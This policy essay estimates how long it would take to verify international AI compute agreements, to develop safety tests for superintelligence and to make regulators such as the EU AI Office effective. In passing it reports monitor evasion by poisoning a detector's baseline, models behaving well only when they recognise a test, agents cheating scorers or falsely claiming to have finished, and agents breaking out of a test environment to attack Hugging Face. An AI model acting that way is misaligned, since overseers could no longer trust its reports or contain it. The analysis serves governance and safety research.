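Chips could eventually report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. Scher and Thiergart allowed two to four years for this. The weak point is the secret key that identifies each chip, because anyone who extracted it could have a different chip answer from the declared address. Until engineers can protect the key from a determined government, checking a register of chips will depend on people visiting the buildings where they are kept.

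### Inspecting data centres

Inspection visits need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and jointly guarded exits could cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart thought countries could have guarded exits in under two years, and cited the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent.

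The number of inspectors needed depends on the smallest site they have to visit. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts (MW) of capacity, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The number of data centres is close to the number of nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards in 1986. Lowering the threshold to 1 MW raises the number of data centres to thousands or tens of thousands, although most of those probably contain no AI chips.

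Inspectors may also have to visit smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and a country that was cheating would have good reason to train models this way. An estimate of less than a year is therefore plausible for first visits to the largest sites, but full coverage would take longer because an inspectorate takes years to grow, as the IAEA's did.

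Every visit would also show a rival's inspectors where a country's computing power is and how much of it there is, and some of it may be used for military or intelligence work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this a "transparency-security tradeoff" and warns that it could cause significant resistance. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres off sensitive military sites, where inspections would be hardest to negotiate.

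Inspectors who can see the chips can also confirm that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting power to the whole building, and checking that it stays off, as the last resort when other methods leave doubts. Countries could therefore verify a shutdown of certain data centres years before they could verify limits on what those data centres do. But a shutdown would cost far more than limits, and governments would probably take longer to accept it.

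### Establishing what the chips compute

Most proposals would let ordinary uses continue, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, such as training a model above an agreed size. They would have to do this without seeing customers' data or the model, which a rival would like to steal.

One fairly simple method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model means moving huge amounts of data between chips, whereas answering questions in text needs very little data to go in or out. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run a chatbot but would be of little use in a large training run. Engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But the limits might rule out generating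 images and video, and they would need revising whenever developers found ways to train with less communication.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) is the most detailed attempt to say which AI agreements countries could verify and when. It describes a more flexible system with two main requirements.

The first is narrow-purpose verification hardware: devices that do one simple job, which operators would install in data centres, for instance on the network cables. Each device would turn the data passing through it into a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the string, but the owner can later use it to prove that a file matches the data that passed through the device.

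The second is a mutually verified data centre. Both sides would build, maintain and guard it together, and neither could read the other's data there. Suppose an operator declares that its chips spent March answering customers' questions. Inspectors would choose some of that work, and the operator would send the original data, encrypted, to this data centre. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints and run tests that both governments had agreed on, such as repeating part of the computation to see whether it gave the same result. Only the test results would leave the building.

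Some of the latest AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program they have both read without showing each other their data. Harack and colleagues think this could allow compliance checks to start quickly for part of the world's compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that confidential computing probably isn't secure against every state.

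A state could also tamper with the hardware. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Adding verification features to such chips would take several years, according to Harack and colleagues, because manufacturers would have to design and produce new models, and data centres would have to buy enough of them to matter.

Separate devices can be much simpler. Two countries could make them together in an older type of chip factory, and Harack and colleagues think designing, building and deploying them might take as little as several months of focused effort. They concede that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing the network version at scale.

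The neutral data centre could easily take longer than the devices. It would contain AI chips from manufacturers that at least one side distrusts, and Scher and Thiergart think the two sides might have to collaborate for years before both trust the hardware. Each country can design sensors on its own, but choosing a site, vetting the chips and guarding the building have to wait until both governments are willing to cooperate.

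The prototypes are at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would tap a data centre's network and record the traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the device is so far a schematic design.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different signal, the electric current that a chip draws. A probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned the pattern of the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with ordinary use, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

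The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. But one alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, and inspectors could pool readings from chips that do the same job to reduce false alarms.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the check. The software learns what permitted work looks like from recordings of the operator's own chips, and the operator can secretly run some training during the recording. Adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. Undisguised training still set off the alarm, so inspectors who tested the monitor with it would have thought the monitor was working.

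Other experiments had similar weaknesses. Kimpson cites Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), who used a chip's electrical current to tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who reached 98% using the chip's own readings. When the work was disguised in a way their software hadn't learned to recognize, detection fell to between 48% and 88% in the first experiment and to 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98% by adding another test.

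An inspector would face a much harder problem than any of these. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and ran on one chip. Nobody in that test adapted the cheating to evade the detector, as a government's engineers would.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Intelligence agencies already have most of the tools for finding hidden data centres: satellites, informants, and records of electricity use, customs and payments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to evade each of them. A country can build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, put the data centre inside a power plant so that its electricity use doesn't stand out, or buy the equipment through shell companies.

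Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW but might miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 chips, or about 0.05% of the world's stock. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt increases about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site would support roughly ten times as much computing after five years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI needs less compute, and the time to respond to cheating would also shrink.

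The people who work at a secret site may be a better source. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices, and the others use whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

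There are precedents for paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three of them received $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch, as Wasil and colleagues recount. A government running a covert project could stop its staff from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. It is unclear how well that would work, since it depends on how many people know about the project, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

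Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding hidden sites. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the search only has to cover chips hidden before the agreement began. That search can run alongside the other work and has no completion date, so a forecaster should treat hidden sites as a lasting risk rather than add years to the timeline for them.

### The Oxford study's five years

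Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions, so that their conclusions would hold even if conditions turned out badly:

1. Developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so the rules will have to cover small sites.
2. Algorithms may improve rapidly, so a given amount of compute may produce far more capable AI.
3. Armies, intelligence agencies and similar institutions will use AI for secret work.
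4. Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

They then judged whether countries could today verify an example from each of five families of agreement, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They gave two examples for regulation because the answers differ so much.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
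| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Working together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
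| Regulate | Rules on computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Politically, the country sharing its knowledge or chips must find the risk of misuse tolerable. For rules on data-centre computation, which matter most for superintelligence, the country goes from finding that risk intolerable to finding it tolerable.

Harack and colleagues chose five years as the period to ask about and didn't calculate it from a schedule of tasks, so their answer isn't a finding that verification takes five years. Elsewhere in the study they write "within a few years", so they may well think that less time would be enough. Their yes also depends on governments making a serious effort throughout. Without the political will to build and install the equipment, they write, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

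### Why estimates range from months to never

| What countries would have | Time needed | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips | Less than 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Jointly guarded exits at data centres | Less than 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Sensors for power use or network traffic | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-proof devices on chips, or new chips with better security | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
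| Simple separate devices | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Verifiable rules on data-centre computation | 5 years or less | Harack and colleagues |
| Verification hardware produced at scale | From 2 years to never | Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board |

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different amounts of access for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can often replace technology. Inspectors who may walk through a data centre and read the code could start almost at once, but it would take years to build equipment that lets them check compliance without seeing so much.

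An intermediate option is for inspectors to read the code only until they have recorded what permitted work looks like. Scher and Thiergart suggest that these inspectors might have to live at the site with limited contact with their own government. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets they learn could be out of date within months or a couple of years.

The very long estimates come from a disagreement about security. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, optimists think verification hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think hardware good enough for rival states is impossible. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they think states could probably get around checks that use chips or devices until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. One is how to recognise code that an operator has written specifically to fool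 a check that reruns the computation.

The four studies are also less independent than they look, and where they agree, the agreement is mostly among one small group of specialists. Scher co-wrote the Oxford study, Miles Brundage co-wrote both that study and the one based on 18 interviews, and the UN board thanks Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Robert Trager for taking part in the discussion behind its brief.

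Preparing for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention took four years. By that rough comparison, five years for AI seems reasonable and Plan A's one to two years seems fast.

### Whether the serious effort has begun

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field needed research funding, pilot programmes and red teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat a system before an enemy does. By December 2026 there was a little of each. G42 had announced its voluntary pilot, and a few researchers had tried to fool their own detectors in the laboratory.

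Governments seem to have done much less. After the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues were still recommending, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that the US government accelerate the development of verification technology. There is no public sign that any government has ordered large quantities of equipment, or that the US and China have discussed a site for a neutral data centre. So the five years of serious effort have probably not started.

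If work started in January 2027, a register and the first inspections could be operating by the end of that year. On Scher and Thiergart's estimates, sensors would follow between January 2028 and January 2030, and tamper-proof devices or more secure chips between January 2029 and January 2032. The Oxford study's five years would also end in January 2032. The later dates may be too early, because there are now probably several times as many chips to equip as Scher and Thiergart assumed.

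Part of this work has to happen in order. Engineers have to design a device before both sides can examine it, both sides have to accept it before factories produce millions, and operators have to install it before anyone can record what permitted work looks like. Meanwhile, governments can set up the register, recruit inspectors and build the neutral data centre. A single government or a charity could also pay for designs and red teaming before negotiations begin, which might shorten the wait after signing by a year or more.

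If companies automate AI research in 2027 or 2028, an agreement would have to rely on registers, site visits, slower connections between chips, and data centre shutdowns. If they automate it in the early 2030s, better equipment for checking compliance could be ready in time, but only if governments start funding it in the next year or two.

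## Whether anyone could tell that a system is safe enough

With the right equipment, inspectors could show that a country had trained a larger model than an agreement allowed, but they still couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous. Only some proposed rules depend on knowing that, so how soon governance could start working depends partly on which rules governments choose.

### Rules with and without a safety test

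Kokotajlo has suggested limiting how AI companies divide up their compute. According to Rodriguez and Cox, a company might have to use 80% of it to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. To enforce this, a regulator would have to know how much compute the company has and be able to tell research from customer service. Some uses would be hard to classify, such as when a company saves its model's answers to customers and trains the next model on them. But all of these questions are about what the chips are doing, so nobody has to find out what goals the model has, or whether it would still obey people if it became more capable.

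Choosing the number takes some judgement, since 20% could prove too generous if researchers became more efficient. Governments could start with a rough figure and tighten it later, as they did with CFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

OpenAI's position on recursive self-improvement does require a safety test. The company wrote that developers shouldn't pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A regulator who had to apply that as a rule would need answers to at least four questions:

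1. Does the system pursue the goals its developers intended, or does it only appear to?
2. Will it behave the same way once it has the power to cause serious harm, which nobody can safely arrange as a test?
3. Will the successors it designs behave that way too?
4. How small does the chance of disaster have to be, and could any available evidence show that it is that small?

Researchers can't yet answer the first three for a superintelligent system. The fourth is partly political.

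A few hours after Amodei set out his principles for legislation, Altman and Brockman proposed combining capability limits with safety requirements. They would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities and raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques grows, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal therefore needs a test of safety for raising a limit, although measuring capability is enough to enforce one.

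Even capability is hard to measure. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

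| Rule | What a regulator has to establish | Needs a safety test? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down data centres | Whether the chips are off | No |
| At most 20% of compute for research | How much compute there is and what it is doing | No |
| A waiting period before a new model helps build the next | When the company started using the model for this | No |
| Limits on capability | How capable the model is | Only to raise the limit |
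| No autonomous self-improvement until it is safe | Whether the system and its successors will behave as intended | Yes |

If nobody has a reliable test, the last rule amounts to a ban when developers must prove that a system is safe, and does very little when regulators must prove that it is dangerous.

Even under the simpler rules, governments would need a safety test before lifting a cap and allowing superintelligence. Under Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the test has no deadline, but the agreement has to last as long as the research takes.

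### Safety cases

The leading candidate for a test is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases before, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to use them for advanced AI, takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

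OpenAI endorsed the idea on 28 September 2026, the day before news reports that it had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally, this documentation would be as good as a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI models behave in new ways at each new level of capability.

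OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the company's own senior managers, such as the chief scientist and the head of safety, would judge safety, and that each could veto a training run. A veto held by several people is a real check, but they all work for a company that is trying to stay ahead of its competitors.

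By November, OpenAI was using safety cases, and it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements were slowing releases. It also conceded that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore trains frontier models in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

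Arguing that a model can't escape is easier than arguing that it wouldn't do harm if it could. But containment helps less once people give a model access to their computers and ask it to do useful work. OpenAI expects alignment to matter more at that stage. A safety case for releasing a superintelligence would have to focus mostly on how it behaves when free to act.

Governments would need a version of all this that outsiders could apply. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because it lists what developers must do, including third-party audits and evaluations for severe risks, but leaves out the steps that have to come first. A law could therefore require audits years before anyone knew how to do them well.

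### What evaluations can show

Evaluators have trouble measuring even what models can do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR wrote that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but they take more time to build and run.

Some failures also first appear during long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when some OpenAI staff used a model trained for long-running work, it failed in new ways that the tests before deployment hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access. Engineers normally make things safer this way, and it worked because the failures were survivable.

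Models can also recognise tests, so a model can pass by behaving well only when it recognises one. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often this happens and block any model that exceeds a set threshold, according to The Indian Express. It is hard to remove every clue that a model is being tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see it. Monitoring a model's reasoning and actions provides further evidence, but OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

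Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are most concerned about how people combine the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that all five tests assume the model doesn't know it is being tested, and that there is a 5% chance this is wrong, in which case the model passes them all. The chance of approving a dangerous model is then about 1 in 20, or 5,000 times higher, even though each test result is the same as before. Tests of AI systems share assumptions, methods and often the AI models that helped write them, and nobody has a good way to measure how much this matters.

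Science usually corrects mistakes like this eventually. As Bowkis and colleagues recount, 19th-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. That mistake didn't hurt anyone in the meantime, but an overconfident safety assessment could cause a company to release a misaligned superintelligence before anyone found the error.

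### How long alignment might take

Nobody has ever aligned a system more capable than people, so there is no base rate for how long it takes. Kokotajlo, who comes closest to giving a number, thinks it will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research.

He argues in part that a misaligned AI could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test, fix and repeat as they do with ordinary bugs. He also expects methods to change several times on the way to superintelligence. Developers may have to stop and redo training runs more than once, and the delays add up. Some safety measures also take time, and he doubts that anyone could align a superintelligence while developing it at maximum speed. Finally, he makes the common-sense point that "most things take more than three months."

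Kokotajlo is more hopeful about a decade with AI help. If developers had a billion human-level AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people, he finds it plausible that they could solve the problem in a few years. His median forecast is that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, which would put a solution in the early 2030s at the earliest. But he assumes that the AI researchers are aligned and aren't deceiving anyone, which somebody would have to establish first, and that the world has slowed down enough to give them the time. Overall, he thinks people won't solve these problems in time.

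In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. He doesn't claim the 50% is precise, and he doesn't estimate how long alignment will take. The 50% reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, and he concludes that the time to pause is now. If he is right, a rule that waits for experts to agree on a safety test will be too late, and governments will have to choose a rule that works without an agreed test. Irving also co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent opinions.

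MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) takes the bleaker view that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding. On that view, a licensing system would fail however well legislators designed it, because nobody has the knowledge regulators would need. MIRI's draft treaty instead relies on halting and limiting development.

MIRI has long been pessimistic, but people at the leading companies now agree with much of its case. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't "clearly on track to". Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots. In *One of AI’s most careful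 thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) explain that developers who penalise a model for cheating sometimes teach it to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes can yet be relied on.

Alex Turner, who recently resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, is more optimistic. According to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected, though he still puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%.

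### Whether AI can speed up the research

The best evidence that AI can help comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The researchers withheld one of the benchmarks from the agents to check whether the improvements were real.

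The best methods beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150.

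Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. The study therefore doesn't show how much AI help would speed up alignment research.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This trial is closer to what companies would need, since a weaker model was helping to align a stronger one. But Sonnet was working to raise the early version's score on that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well aligned it was.

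A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

All ten problems already had benchmarks, so the agents could improve a score that people had chosen. Nobody asked them to find an unknown failure or to decide whether a model was safe overall. A regulator would need that work done, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to be least trustworthy at it. If developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of today's errors are still easy to catch. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried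 to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

AI will also speed up research on making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only after days of work and can't be studied in half-hour experiments. Alignment could then fall further behind capability even if AI shortens the time it needs. A cap on capability or compute would reduce that risk by giving researchers time to use the AI they already have.

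## How long regulators take to become effective

Even a cap on compute, which needs no safety test, requires a regulator with legal authority, technical standards, trained staff, access to information about what companies are doing, and the willingness to punish those that break the rules. The European Union has gone further than anyone else in building such a regulator. Its AI Act is the first comprehensive law on AI, but more than five and a half years after the European Commission proposed it, the regulator is still at the stage of sending companies questions.

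### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The Act bans some uses of AI outright and sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. The duty to address loss of control is the closest thing in force to a rule on superintelligence.

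| Step | Date | Since the previous step | Since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – | – |
| European Parliament approves it | March 2024 | 35 months | 2.9 years |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 5 months | 3.3 years |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 6 months | 3.8 years |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 6 months | 4.3 years |
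| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 months | 5.3 years |
| First formal requests for information | August 2026 | 3–4 weeks | 5.3 years |
| Duties for high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 15 months | 6.6 years |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 | 8 months | 7.3 years |

Politicians took a little over three years to write the EU AI Act and bring it into force. Legislators wrote a further two-year delay into the Act so that companies and officials could prepare. During the second year of that delay, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the Commission couldn't yet enforce. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives most of the dates on which the Act's duties apply.

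The 5.3-year figure somewhat overstates how long it took to regulate these models, because the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for them. The European Parliament added its version of such rules to the bill in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, and the Commission's powers began a little over three years later. So three years is a fair estimate when a suitable bill is already under discussion, and five when a government starts from nothing.

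The AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission, used its powers soon after getting them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

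If the answers aren't good enough, the Office can evaluate a model itself, order changes and finally impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had done more than ask questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that the process always starts with requests for information and that investigations are possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). An open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) urged EU leaders to back evaluations, removal from the market and fines as next steps.

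Two other EU laws on technology companies give a rough idea of when the first AI Act fine might come. The first fines under the Digital Markets Act, on Apple and Meta, came in April 2025, 13 months after the companies' duties began. The first under the Digital Services Act, on X, came in December 2025, 27 months after the largest platforms' duties began. Counting the same intervals from August 2026 would put the first fine between September 2027 and November 2028. But two cases are a small sample, and the Commission may never find a breach worth fining.

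### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts in August 2027. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect and postponed the first set by 16 months and the second by 12. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

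These harmonised standards are detailed specifications, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission published the reference to the first one, on quality management, only in autumn 2026 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). Most member states also missed their August 2025 deadline to name a contact point for enforcement, and only 8 of the 27 had done so by March 2026 (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

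The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. One central office enforces them, so there was no need to wait for 27 governments. Instead of formal standards, they rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in about ten months. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. Rules on superintelligence would also apply to a handful of companies, so the general-purpose rules are probably a better guide to their timing than the slower part of the Act.

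The faster method has a drawback. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office has little control over the definitions it enforces against. Developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions.

### What the regulator can see

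OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three weeks before the AI Office got its powers, so the case became an early test of the EU AI Act. But the agents broke out of a test environment, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

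A law designed mainly for products on the market may cover a company's internal use of AI models late or not at all. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about superintelligence, because a company that automated its own research would be using its most dangerous models internally, perhaps for months, before it sold them.

The Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Virkkunen said in November that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some incidents from the press. On 6 November her officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. She added that companies sometimes don't know what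 their own agents are doing, which a reporting duty won't fix.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena. This would require the companies' cooperation, and most of them are outside Europe. The Commission's strongest sanction is to shut a company out of the European market, which would be expensive for the company but wouldn't stop it from training a model in the United States or China.

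### Staff and the size of the job

According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply before the powers began that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Press counts of the unit in the summer were 35 to 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 people as an addition to the Office, but AP may have counted existing staff as new, since 38 is so close to the size of the safety unit.

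The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that supervising the most capable models would take more than 150 people, as Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports. Hiring them is hard, largely because the EU's fixed salary scales can't compete with pay at AI companies. For most of its preparation period, from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, the safety unit also had no permanent head, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

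The EU AI Office as a whole has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and most of them are unrelated to superintelligence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that the Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, who first met shortly before enforcement began.

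With enough money, an AI regulator could grow much faster than the IAEA's inspectorate, which expanded along with the number of nuclear plants. But people would still need time to gain experience, and the best candidates already work for the companies the regulator would supervise.

Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, well over twice the size of the EU's safety unit. But it is a research body that tests models with the companies' cooperation, and it can't fine a developer or order one to stop.

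The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in a similar position. It belongs to the government's standards agency, which isn't a regulator. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) credits CAISI with a working evaluation programme that has produced reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with the British institute, a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3. The paper found no public evidence of how other agencies use the results.

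A government that wanted an effective regulator quickly could give one of these institutes legal powers and avoid years of recruiting. This would still require a law, and the institutes might lose some of the goodwill that now gets them access.

### American state laws

American states have moved faster than the EU, mostly with narrower laws.

| Law | Signed | Duty starts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
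| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 2028 (audits) | At least 17 months |

The length of the gap seems to depend on what the law requires. California mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which they can do with their existing staff. Illinois requires audits, so somebody has to train auditors and decide what they should check. Work done by outsiders takes longest, as with the EU's harmonised standards.

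These gaps are minimums, because a legislature can postpone a duty before it takes effect. Colorado passed a broader AI law in May 2024 that was due to take effect in February 2026, but postponed it in August 2025.

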